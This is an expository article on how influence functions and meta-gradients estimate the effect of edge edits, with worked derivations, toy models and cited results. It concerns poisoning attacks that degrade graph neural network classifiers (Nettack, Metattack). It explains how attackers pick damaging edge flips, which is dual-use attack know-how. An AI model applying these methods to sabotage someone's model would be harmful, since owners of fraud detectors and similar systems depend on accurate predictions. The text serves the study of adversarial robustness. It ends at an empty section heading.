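# Influence functions and meta-gradients in attacks on graph neural networks

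## What is the attacker trying to compute, and why is it too expensive to compute directly?

Influence functions and meta-gradients estimate how a machine-learning model would change if its training data changed. Researchers have used both to attack graph neural networks (GNNs), models that represent each node in a graph by combining its own features with those of its neighbours. The attacker adds or deletes a few edges, the owner trains a model on the altered graph, and the model then misclassifies nodes that it would otherwise have got right. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to evade a fraud detector. The experiments on these attacks, however, use research models and a handful of public benchmark graphs.

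To pick the most damaging edges, the attacker would have to know what model results from training on each possible altered graph. Training a model for every candidate takes far too long, so influence functions and meta-gradients are used to estimate the effect of retraining instead.

### The models

The usual task is node classification on a single, partly labelled graph. In Cora-ML, a standard benchmark, the nodes are 2,810 papers, the 7,981 edges are citations, and each paper belongs to one of seven topics. The model trains on the whole graph, the words in every abstract, and the topics of only some papers, then predicts the remaining topics. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses the topics of 10% of the papers for training in its experiments. Since training also uses the unlabelled papers and their citations, editing any edge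 changes the training data.

Let $N$ be the number of nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table with $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 if not. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, treat citations as undirected, which makes $A$ symmetric. A second matrix, $X$, holds one row of features per node, here a record of which words occur in the paper. Their graph convolutional network (GCN), in its common two-layer form, is

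$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own features when it averages over its neighbours. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix with the entry $d_u + 1$ for node $u$, where $d_u$ is the node's degree, the number of its neighbours. $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are the weights that training adjusts, and $\theta$ stands for the two together. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities, so that $Z_{vc}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$ for node $v$. Training minimises the cross-entropy over the set $V_L$ of labelled nodes, where $c_v$ is the known class of node $v$:

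$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta, A) = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v}.$$

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, took the ReLU out. The two weight matrices then multiply into one, $W$, and the model becomes the simple graph convolution (SGC):

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W).$$

The product $\hat A^2 X$ has no learned parameters, so one can compute it once and then fit a multi-class logistic regression on the result. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. The loss in accuracy is small. Wu and colleagues reported test accuracies on Cora (a close relative of Cora-ML with 2,708 nodes) of 81.0% for the SGC and 81.4% for the GCN. On Citeseer, another citation network, the SGC scored one percentage point higher than the GCN. Both models owe much of their accuracy to the edges. Kipf and Welling reported 81.5%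 on Cora for the GCN and 55.1% for a network that used the same features but no graph.

### How one flip reaches nodes it does not touch

An edge flip is the insertion of a missing edge or the deletion of an existing one. Its effect spreads beyond the two endpoints because of the normalisation in $\hat A$. For two neighbours $u$ and $v$,

$$\hat A_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}.$$

Suppose $u$ and $v$ each have three neighbours, so that the weight between them is $1/4$. The attacker now joins $u$ to some distant node $w$. The degree of $u$ rises to four, and the weight between $u$ and $v$ drops to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.224. Although no edge at $v$ has been added or removed, $v$ now receives less from $u$, and in the second layer it also receives some of what $u$ has collected from $w$. Because of this propagation effect, a flip in a two-layer network with fixed model parameters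 can change the prediction for any node within two hops of either endpoint, but for none further away.

The flip can also affect predictions through training. If a labelled node lies within those two hops, the flip changes the training loss and, generally, the weights that minimise it. If no labelled node lies that close, neither changes. Because every node shares the same weights, this parameter shift can alter predictions for nodes far from the flip. Computing the propagation effect takes only one more pass through the existing model, while computing the parameter shift requires retraining.

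### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Jin and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the owner has already trained the model, and the attacker changes the graph it makes predictions on. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. Evasion is easier to analyse, but it fits this task badly. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) points out that the nodes to classify are already part of the graph at training time, so a realistic attacker has to expect the owner to train on the manipulated data.

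Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one or a few chosen nodes. It is direct if the attacker may edit edges at the target. Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack if the attacker may edit only edges at other nodes. An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes, so no single neighbourhood matters very much.

A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. A gray-box attacker sees the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the target model. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes the usual procedure in this setting: the attacker trains a surrogate model on the same data, finds edits that fool the surrogate, and relies on those edits also fooling the target. A black-box attacker lacks the training labels as well and can only query the model for outputs.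 The term "gray-box" can be misleading because it depends on access to the training labels. Jin and colleagues apply it to Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann's attack, which requires those labels but assumes no knowledge of the target classifier.

Whatever the attacker knows, the number of changes has a ceiling, the budget $\Delta$. For untargeted attacks it is usually a percentage of the edges in the clean graph. A ceiling alone does not stop an edited graph from looking odd, so Zügner and colleagues add a test on the degree distribution. They suppose that degrees follow a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, and estimate the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{\min}$:

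$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

They then compute the log-likelihood of the degrees in the clean and altered graphs twice, once with a single exponent for the pooled degrees and once with a separate exponent for each graph. A flip is allowed only if twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods stays below about 0.004. This threshold is very strict, because two samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time.

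Zügner and Günnemann keep the degree test and also rule out any flip that would leave a node with no edges. When they ran their attack on Citeseer with and without the degree test, the test did not significantly reduce the damage to a GCN. This result covers only one graph and one kind of attack, but it suggests that the constraint keeps the edits inconspicuous and does little to protect the model.

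### The bilevel problem

One can now write down what the poisoning attacker wants. Let $\Phi(A)$ be the set of altered graphs that respect the budget and the other constraints. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(A'), A'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(A') = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta, A').$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective contains the solution of another optimisation. The inner level, on the right, is the owner's training run, which takes an altered graph $A'$ and finds the weights $\theta^*(A')$ that best fit the labelled nodes. At the outer level, the attacker chooses among altered graphs according to the loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ of the freshly trained model. The altered graph affects this loss both directly (the propagation effect) and through $\theta^*$ (the parameter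 shift). An evasion attacker uses the same formula with $\theta^*(A)$, the weights from the clean graph, in place of $\theta^*(A')$, and so needs to solve the inner problem only once.

The formula does not specify $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$. The attacker would like to maximise the loss on the unlabelled nodes, but cannot compute it without their true labels. Zügner and Günnemann offer two substitutes. The first is the training loss. They reason that a model which cannot fit even its labelled nodes will very likely do badly on the others, although a low training loss does not guarantee good generalisation, since the model may be overfitted. The second is the loss on the unlabelled nodes, computed with predicted labels in place of the true ones. The attacker gets these predictions from a model trained on the clean graph. They are used only to compute the attack loss, and the inner training run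 still uses only the known labels.

At a budget of 5%, the second substitute, which uses predicted labels, mostly works better than the training loss. It raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, while the training loss raised it to 22.0% and 30.3%. At 10% on Cora-ML, the training loss did better, reaching 37.3% against 34.5%. Zügner and Günnemann also tested the attack with the true labels, which no real attacker would have. At 5%, this version did no better than predicted labels on Cora-ML (21.0%) or Citeseer (34.2%), but did somewhat better on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs (25.6% against 22.5%). Missing labels therefore seem to be a minor handicap on these graphs compared with the inner problem, perhaps because a model that is right about five times in six supplies mostly correct labels.

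### The price of retraining

The obvious method is to try every flip, retrain, and keep the one that does the most harm. Cora-ML, which is a small graph, has

$$\frac{2810 \times 2809}{2} = 3{,}946{,}645$$

pairs of nodes, each of which is a possible flip. At one second per training run, scoring them all takes about 46 days. That pays for a single flip. A budget of 5% of 7,981 edges allows about 399, and because each flip changes the value of the others, a greedy attacker who takes the best flip, updates the graph and starts again would need close to 50 years. A hundred machines in parallel would bring this down to six months. Greedy search is itself a shortcut, since the best set of 399 flips need not contain the best single flip, and the number of such sets has about 1,766 digits.

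One second per training run is a rough but reasonable estimate. Kipf and Welling reported four seconds to train a GCN on Cora with the graphics hardware of the time. A faster machine or a simpler model would shorten each run, but the number of node pairs still grows with the square of the number of nodes. Pubmed, with 19,717 nodes, has about 194 million pairs.

A GCN would also need more than one retraining per flip, because its loss is not convex and two runs from different starting weights end in different models. Zügner and Günnemann trained each target model ten times on each of five splits of the data. With a budget of 1%, about 80 flips, the predicted-label version of their attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.4 points. The effect of one flip on accuracy must be far smaller than that. The loss is a finer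 measure than accuracy, but it also depends on the starting weights, so an attacker would need to average over several runs per flip to get reliable scores. The SGC largely avoids this problem, which is one reason to use it as a surrogate. Over ten runs on Cora, Wu and colleagues found no variation in its accuracy to one decimal place.

### Nettack and the fixed surrogate

Nettack, the targeted attack that Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the inner problem. The attacker trains a two-layer SGC once, on the clean graph, and from then on holds its weights $W$ fixed. For a target node $v_0$ with current class $c_{\text{old}}$, the score of an altered graph is

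$$\max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat A'^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat A'^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\hat A'$ is the normalised matrix of the altered graph. The score is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the old one, and once it turns positive the surrogate misclassifies the target. Softmax drops out because it rescales all the classes of a node alike. Since $XW$ is constant, only one row of $\hat A'^2$ matters, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time after a flip. Nettack can therefore score each flip exactly on the surrogate, with no gradient and no retraining. It makes the best admissible change to an edge or a feature, and repeats until the budget runs out.

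This is very effective against single nodes. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, direct attacks on Cora-ML cut the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.01, even though the GCN was trained from scratch on the altered graph. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes reduced the share only to 0.61, and influencer attacks reduced it only to 0.67. An attacker with that budget can outnumber the target's genuine neighbours, so it is plausible that the propagation effect causes most of the drop in accuracy and that ignoring the parameter shift weakens the attack only slightly.

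Keeping the weights fixed works much less well for untargeted attacks. Zügner and Günnemann used their own attack to modify 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A GCN with weights trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.83 on the modified graph, down from 0.85 on the clean one. Weights trained on the modified graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. A score computed with fixed weights would therefore have rated those edge changes as nearly harmless. Nettack is also slow when it can edit every node. When adapted to the untargeted task, it did not finish on Cora-ML within three days.

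An attacker targeting overall accuracy therefore needs the parameter shift, and can approximate it in two ways without retraining the model for every candidate change. An influence function starts from one trained model and estimates, to first order, how much its weights would move if changing an edge altered the training loss. To compute a meta-gradient, the attacker treats the entries of $A$ as variables and differentiates the attack loss back through the training steps.

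## How does an influence function estimate the effect of changing an edge?

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far an estimate moves when some of the data are wrong. Jaeckel described the idea in 1972 as the "infinitesimal jackknife", and Hampel developed it in 1974. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces its forerunners to the 1940s. Statisticians used it to find the observations that most affected a fitted regression, usually with very little data. For example, a 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to much larger models.

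The sample mean is the simplest case. If we drop one number, $x$, from $n$ numbers with mean $m$, the mean moves by exactly $(m-x)/(n-1)$, whereas the influence function gives $(m-x)/n$. To get this estimate, we lower the weight on $x$ slightly, measure how fast the mean moves, and assume that rate holds until the weight reaches zero. The estimate is too small because the mean moves faster as the weight on $x$ falls and less total weight remains. With ten numbers, it is a tenth too small. Estimates for graph models are also too small, for much the same reason.

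### Deriving the change in the model's weights

The derivation requires a training loss that is smooth and has a single minimum. The SGC meets this condition once one adds a penalty on large weights. Let $z_v$ be row $v$ of $\hat A^2X$, the features of node $v$ after two rounds of averaging over neighbours. This row is the node's representation. If $\ell(z_v, c_v; \theta)$ is the loss on a single labelled node, training minimises

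$$R(\theta) = \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell(z_v, c_v; \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, known as a ridge or $L_2$ term. Call the minimiser $\hat\theta$. The gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further.

Now add $\varepsilon$ times the loss $\ell_*$ on some example. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the example joins the training set, and with $\varepsilon = -1$ an example that was already there leaves it. The new minimiser $\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfies an optimality condition of its own:

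$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_*(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta = \theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in the weights, and $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Approximating both gradients by straight lines around $\hat\theta$ gives

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_*(\hat\theta) + \big[H + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_*(\hat\theta)\big]\Delta.$$

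The first term is zero, so

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\,\big[H + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_*(\hat\theta)\big]^{-1}\nabla \ell_*(\hat\theta).$$

Koh and Liang then keep only the terms proportional to $\varepsilon$. This removes the $\varepsilon$ inside the brackets and leaves the influence function:

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla \ell_*(\hat\theta).$$

Stopping the derivation one line earlier gives a different estimate, a single Newton step from $\hat\theta$ on the new training loss. Newton's method minimises a function by repeatedly jumping to the minimum of its local quadratic approximation, and this estimate is the first jump. It differs from the influence function only in using the Hessian of the loss on the changed data instead of the original data.

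An attacker cares about the weights only because they determine the attack loss. By the chain rule, that loss changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_*(\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_*$ gives the direction in which the example was pushing the weights, and $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a change in the weights. If the training loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the same push moves the weights a hundred times as far in the flatter direction, where the rest of the data constrains them less. Koh and Liang showed the importance of $H^{-1}$ using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, but only because pixel values are never negative.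 With $H^{-1}$, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

The same derivation covers the replacement of one example by another. Removing the old version and adding the new one gives

$$\Delta \approx -H^{-1}\big[\nabla \ell(z', c; \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z, c; \hat\theta)\big].$$

(Koh and Liang print the corresponding approximation with the opposite sign, which contradicts their own derivation.) The new input $z'$ need not be close to the old one, because the approximation varies the importance of the two versions, not the inputs themselves. Koh and Liang pointed out that this suits discrete data, such as text, but they did not test it. Edges are also discrete, because an attacker cannot insert a fraction of one.

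### Avoiding the inverse

With $n$ training examples and $p$ weights, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Citeseer has 3,703 features and six classes, so an SGC with a bias term for each class has 22,224 weights, and its Hessian has about 494 million entries. A large machine can invert a matrix of this size, but the computation grows quickly with the number of weights.

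The attacker never needs $H^{-1}$ itself, only the vector

$$s = H^{-1}\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta),$$

which is the solution of the linear system $Hs = \nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta)$. Once the attacker has $s$, the estimated effect of any candidate edit is minus the inner product of $s$ with the change that the edit causes in the training gradient. A single solve therefore serves millions of candidates. A Newton step offers no such saving, because every candidate has its own Hessian.

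Koh and Liang find $s$ without ever writing down $H$. For any vector $v$, the product $Hv$ is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the weights move along $v$, and computing it takes about as long as computing a gradient. The method of conjugate gradients needs only such products. It finds $s$ by minimising $\tfrac12 t^{\top}Ht - t^{\top}\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ over $t$, exactly after at most $p$ steps and approximately after far fewer. Each step still passes through all the training data, so for large datasets Koh and Liang prefer a method that samples one example at a time. It starts from $s_0 = v$, with $v = \nabla \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$, and repeats

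$$s_j = v + (I - \nabla^2 \ell_j)\,s_{j-1},$$

where $\nabla^2\ell_j$ is the Hessian of a randomly drawn example. To see why this works, put the average Hessian in place of the random one. The sequence then settles where $s = v + (I-H)s$, which is the same as $Hs = v$. The losses must first be scaled down so that the sequence converges.

Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on one test image, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes when each image was removed and the model retrained. Ten runs of 5,000 random steps were enough to compute $s$ accurately, for a total of 50,000 draws, which is fewer than the number of training images.

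They also used influence to build a poisoning attack on an image classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish, with all but its top layer frozen. To change the prediction for one test image, they altered the pixels of one of the 1,800 training images by too little for anyone to see, retraining the model after each adjustment. They repeated this separately for each of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and changed the prediction for 335 of them. The attack depended on adjusting pixels gradually, which can't be done with edges.

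### Treating an edge as a change of representations

Removing an edge from a graph alters the representations of many nodes at once, whereas removing an example in ordinary classification leaves the other examples unchanged. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) relies on the SGC computing $\hat A^2X$ before it fits any weights. Removing an edge therefore affects the fitting only by replacing some of the labelled rows of this matrix.

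Let $\hat A'$ be the normalised adjacency matrix after the removal of edge $e$. The representations change by

$$\Delta Z = \big(\hat A'^2 - \hat A^2\big)X,$$

and $\delta_k$, row $k$ of this matrix, is the change for node $k$. Chen and colleagues remove each labelled node's old representation from the training set and add the new one with the same label. Adding up the replacement formula over all labelled nodes gives their estimate for an edge:

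$$\hat\theta(-e) - \hat\theta \approx -H^{-1}\sum_{k \in V_L}\big[\nabla \ell(z_k + \delta_k, c_k; \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z_k, c_k; \hat\theta)\big].$$

The changes $\delta_k$ are exact and include the edge's effect on its endpoints' degrees. The method approximates only the model's response to them. Nodes out of the edge's reach have $\delta_k = 0$ and drop out of the sum. In Chen and colleagues' split of Cora, only 140 of the 2,708 nodes have labels, so the sum usually has few terms. If it has none, the estimate is correctly zero.

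Removing a node $i$ takes away all its edges and, if it has a label, its own term in the training loss:

$$\hat\theta(-i) - \hat\theta \approx \mathbb 1[i \in V_L]\,H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i, c_i; \hat\theta) - H^{-1}\!\!\sum_{k \in V_L,\,k \neq i}\!\big[\nabla \ell(z_k + \delta_k, c_k; \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z_k, c_k; \hat\theta)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1[i \in V_L]$ equals one if node $i$ has a label and zero if not. Both formulas differ slightly from the printed ones. Chen and colleagues average the Hessian over the $N$ training nodes, so their edge formula should include a factor of $1/N$, but it doesn't. Their node formula has a minus sign in front of its first term, which is inconsistent with their own rule for removing a representation.

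The edge formula doesn't require the edge to have existed before, so it works equally well for an insertion. However, it estimates only the parameter shift, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*. To predict the loss at an unlabelled node close to the edge, an attacker must add the propagation effect.

### A model with one weight

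A model small enough to solve by hand makes the error visible. It has a single weight $w$ and predicts the value $wz$ for a node with representation $z$. Two training nodes, $s$ and $t$, both have label 1. Node $s$ has $z_s = 1$. Node $t$ has $z_t = 1 - a$, where $a$ is the adjacency entry for a candidate edge, 0 if the edge is absent and 1 if it is present. One can picture $t$ as a node with feature 1, and the edge as leading to an unlabelled node with feature $-1$ that cancels it out. With squared loss and a ridge term of strength 1, training minimises

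$$R(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12\big((1-a)w-1\big)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2.$$

Without the edge, the derivative is $3w - 2$, so training ends at $w = 2/3$. With the edge, $z_t$ is zero, so the middle term is constant, the derivative becomes $2w - 1$, and training ends at $w = 1/2$. Inserting the edge lowers the weight by exactly $1/6$. For a test node with label 1 and $z = 1$, whose $z$ the edge does not change, the prediction gets worse, falling from $2/3$ to $1/2$.

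The influence function works from the trained model at $w = 2/3$. The gradient of the loss on a node with label 1 is $z(wz-1)$. For $t$ this equals $-1/3$ before the insertion and 0 after it. The Hessian is 3, one unit from each training node and one from the ridge term. The estimate is

$$\Delta w \approx -\tfrac13\Big[0 - \big(-\tfrac13\big)\Big] = -\tfrac19,$$

which is two thirds of the true change of $-1/6$. This calculation uses the full change in the gradient between $a = 0$ and $a = 1$; the derivative at $a = 0$ is a different quantity.

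The estimate has the right sign because it accounts for the force that the edge removes. At $w = 2/3$, the two training nodes each push the weight up with a force of $1/3$, and the ridge term pushes it down with a force of $2/3$. Inserting the edge removes the push from $t$, so the weight must fall. This argument always holds in a convex model with a single weight, because if the new training loss slopes upward at the old minimum, its own minimum is at a smaller weight.

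The estimate is too small because $t$ contributed one of the three units of curvature, and the insertion removes that unit as well as $t$'s gradient. The influence function divides the gradient, of magnitude $1/3$, by the old curvature of 3. A Newton step divides it by the new curvature of 2 and gives $-1/6$, the exact answer. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that a Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, since its error comes only from third and higher derivatives. It is no longer exact for cross-entropy, but it was very accurate in most of their experiments with logistic regression.

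The estimated effect on the test loss is further off. The test loss, $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, actually rises from $1/18$ to $1/8$, an increase of about 0.069. Multiplying its gradient, $-1/3$, by the estimated change in $w$, $-1/9$, gives about 0.037. Even the correct change in $w$ would give only about 0.056, because the chain rule treats the test loss as linear in $w$, when it is quadratic. An attacker can avoid this part of the error by evaluating the test loss at the estimated weight.

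### When the error matters

Inserting the edge in the toy model has the same effect as deleting node $t$ from the training set. Koh and colleagues derive how far the influence estimate falls short for deletions like this. In a linear classifier, the Newton estimate of the change in a test prediction equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the deleted point's leverage, its share of the curvature in its own direction. Node $t$ has leverage $1/3$, so dividing the influence estimate of $-1/9$ by $2/3$ gives a Newton estimate of $-1/6$.

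The estimate is too large when the edge is already there and the attacker considers deleting it. The starting weight is $1/2$, the curvature is 2 and the gradient at $t$ changes from 0 to $-1/2$, so the estimate is $+1/4$, while the true change is $+1/6$. Koh and colleagues note the same reversal for adding training points. A flip on a real graph replaces representations rather than only adding or removing them, so the estimate of its effect may be too large or too small, depending on whether the new representations give the loss more or less curvature than the old ones did.

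Because leverage varies between points, the estimates are too small by different factors, and an attacker who uses them to rank the candidates can get the order wrong. Suppose two edits have estimated effects of 0.12 and 0.10, and the points they remove have leverages of 0.1 and 0.5. The corrected effects are about 0.13 and 0.20, so the second edit actually has the larger effect. When the model has many weights, even the sign of an estimate can be wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed a synthetic dataset in which the influence and Newton estimates of the change in a test prediction have opposite signs for some groups of training points.

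The approximation has worked better on real data. On each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues tested the removal of 1,700 groups of training points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training set. They chose many of the groups to make the approximation as poor as possible. The estimates were mostly smaller than the true effects, often by a lot, but the rank correlation between the two was between 0.89 and 0.99. They could not fully explain this, and their theory allows for much worse results.

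The shortfall is largest when the model has many parameters for its amount of data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes computing a separate Newton step for each training point and adding the results. For logistic regression, this only requires dividing each point's influence by $1 - h$, which adds very little computation. In tests on image, text and audio data, the corrected estimates were close to the results of retraining, while plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect. The plain estimates were comparably accurate only when examples far outnumbered parameters or the ridge penalty was strong. Semi-supervised node classification usually has more parameters than labelled nodes (Cora, for example, has 140 labelled nodes and 1,433 features), so the penalty is especially important there.

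In their later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove how the errors scale when one random example is removed from a logistic regression on $n$ random Gaussian examples with $d$ features. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is about $d/n^2$ for a Newton step and about $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for an influence function, which is $\sqrt d$ times as large. The proof assumes that $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, so it cannot be applied directly to a graph like Cora. It does confirm that ignoring the change in the Hessian can cause most of the influence function's error, even in a well-behaved problem.

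### How well the estimates match retraining on graphs

Chen and colleagues also use the Newton step to bound the error of their edge formula. Their bound on the distance from the retrained weights to the Newton step depends on how quickly the Hessian changes as the weights move. It grows with the square of the change in the training gradient and shrinks with the cube of the smallest curvature, including the ridge penalty. Their bound on the distance from the Newton step to the influence estimate grows in proportion to the change in the gradient and shrinks in proportion to that curvature. Estimates should therefore be better with a stronger penalty, a loss whose curvature varies little, and edges whose removal barely changes the representations of labelled nodes.

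The bound is very loose, so it is useful mainly for showing these tendencies. It is always at least as large as the estimate, so it can never guarantee that the estimate has the right sign. In the toy model, with consistent averaging over the training nodes, the bound is $1/6$, the same size as the true change, while the actual error is $1/18$.

The tests against retraining are more encouraging. On Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, Chen and colleagues removed either edges or labelled nodes, retrained the SGC each time, and compared the actual change in validation loss with the estimate. They also tested dropping a node's term from the training loss without changing the graph. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.847 to 0.981 across these experiments. They also found high correlations on three larger graphs, using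 10,000 randomly chosen edges from each. An appendix to their paper reports a high correlation for 10,000 random edge insertions on each of Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, although Heo and colleagues describe insertions as unexplored before their own work.

These figures are less informative about the edges an attacker would choose. Chen and colleagues observe that influence roughly follows a power law, with a small proportion of edges accounting for most of it. A rank correlation gives the ordering of the many nearly harmless edges as much weight as the ordering of the few harmful ones. The approximation can also be least accurate for the largest effects, since they tend to come with large changes in the gradient.

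As expected, when Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty on Citeseer, the estimates became less accurate and the rank correlation fell. Edges between high-degree nodes had little influence, and their estimates stayed relatively close to the true values, probably because one neighbour among many has little effect on an average. The toy model's estimate also becomes less accurate as the penalty weakens. With a ridge term of strength $\lambda$ in place of 1, the estimate is $(1+\lambda)/(2+\lambda)$ times the true change: 92% of it at $\lambda = 10$, 67% at $\lambda = 1$ and 52% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

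Flipping many edges adds a further error, because the influence function estimates the effect of a set of edges by summing the estimates for each edge. Chen and colleagues tested this on Cora by removing between 2 and 350 random edges at once, 5,000 times for each set size. The estimates stayed highly correlated with the actual effects, but underestimated them by more as the sets grew. An attack is a harder test than random removal, because an attacker picks edges that all push the model in the same direction, often near the same labelled nodes, and each removal changes the curvature that the next estimate relies on.

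Recomputing the estimates after every flip is safer but slow. Scoring every existing edge of Cora took Chen and colleagues 25 seconds, compared with 371 seconds for retraining the SGC once per edge. On Pubmed the times were 35 and 900 seconds. At the Cora rate of 0.0049 seconds per edge, scoring all 3.7 million node pairs in Cora, insertions included, would take about five hours. Repeating this for each of the 271 flips in a 5% budget would take eight weeks.

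## Do influence estimates hold for nonlinear graph networks?

Chen and colleagues obtained their high correlations on the SGC, whose training loss has a single minimum, whereas the loss of a GCN can have many. An attacker can still evaluate the influence formula at whatever weights training produced, but the derivation does not guarantee that the result will be close to the effect of retraining. Influence estimates and retraining often disagree badly on image classifiers. Heo and colleagues later adapted the method to nonlinear graph networks and report close agreement, but they compared the estimates with a kind of fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

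### What fails without a single minimum

The convex derivation follows one minimum as the data change. If the loss has several minima, the owner's next training run may end in a different one, depending on the initial weights. This can happen even in a linear model if it has more weights than labelled nodes and no ridge penalty. Suppose a model predicts $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$, and its only labelled node has representation $(1,1)$ and label 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this node perfectly, and gradient descent from $(0,0)$ stops at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. An edit then changes the node's representation to $(1,0)$. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ now ends at $(1,0)$, but from the trained weights it ends at $(1,\tfrac12)$, because the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is zero. For a test node with representation $(0,1)$, the prediction drops from $\tfrac12$ to 0 in the first run and stays at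 $\tfrac12$ in the second.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call these two procedures a cold start and a warm start. Influence functions are closer to the warm start, since they describe small movements around the trained weights. A poisoning attacker needs to predict the result of a cold start, because the owner trains a new model on the altered graph. The two can differ substantially because a four-layer GCN with 32 hidden units per layer has about 48,000 weights on Cora but only 140 labels to fit them.

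Early stopping causes another problem because the derivation assumes that the training gradient is zero, and owners often stop before that point to avoid overfitting. The one-weight model from the previous section converges to $w = 2/3$ without the candidate edge and to $1/2$ with it. Suppose training on the clean graph stopped early, at $w = 0.6$. If training then resumes until convergence with the edge inserted, the weight falls by 0.1. Without the edge, it would have risen by 0.067. The edge therefore lowers the weight by 0.167, but the observed fall is only 0.1 because the extra training offsets the rest.

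Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, for two more passes through the data without removing anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

Finally, the formula requires an invertible Hessian. The loss of a neural network may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, so the usual remedy is damping, or adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian. As Bae and colleagues explain, this has the same effect as adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$ to the training loss, where $\theta_s$ are the trained weights. The owner's training run contains no such penalty. Stronger damping also makes the estimated change smaller, so the estimate depends partly on the attacker's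 choice of $\lambda$.

### How far the estimates stray from retraining

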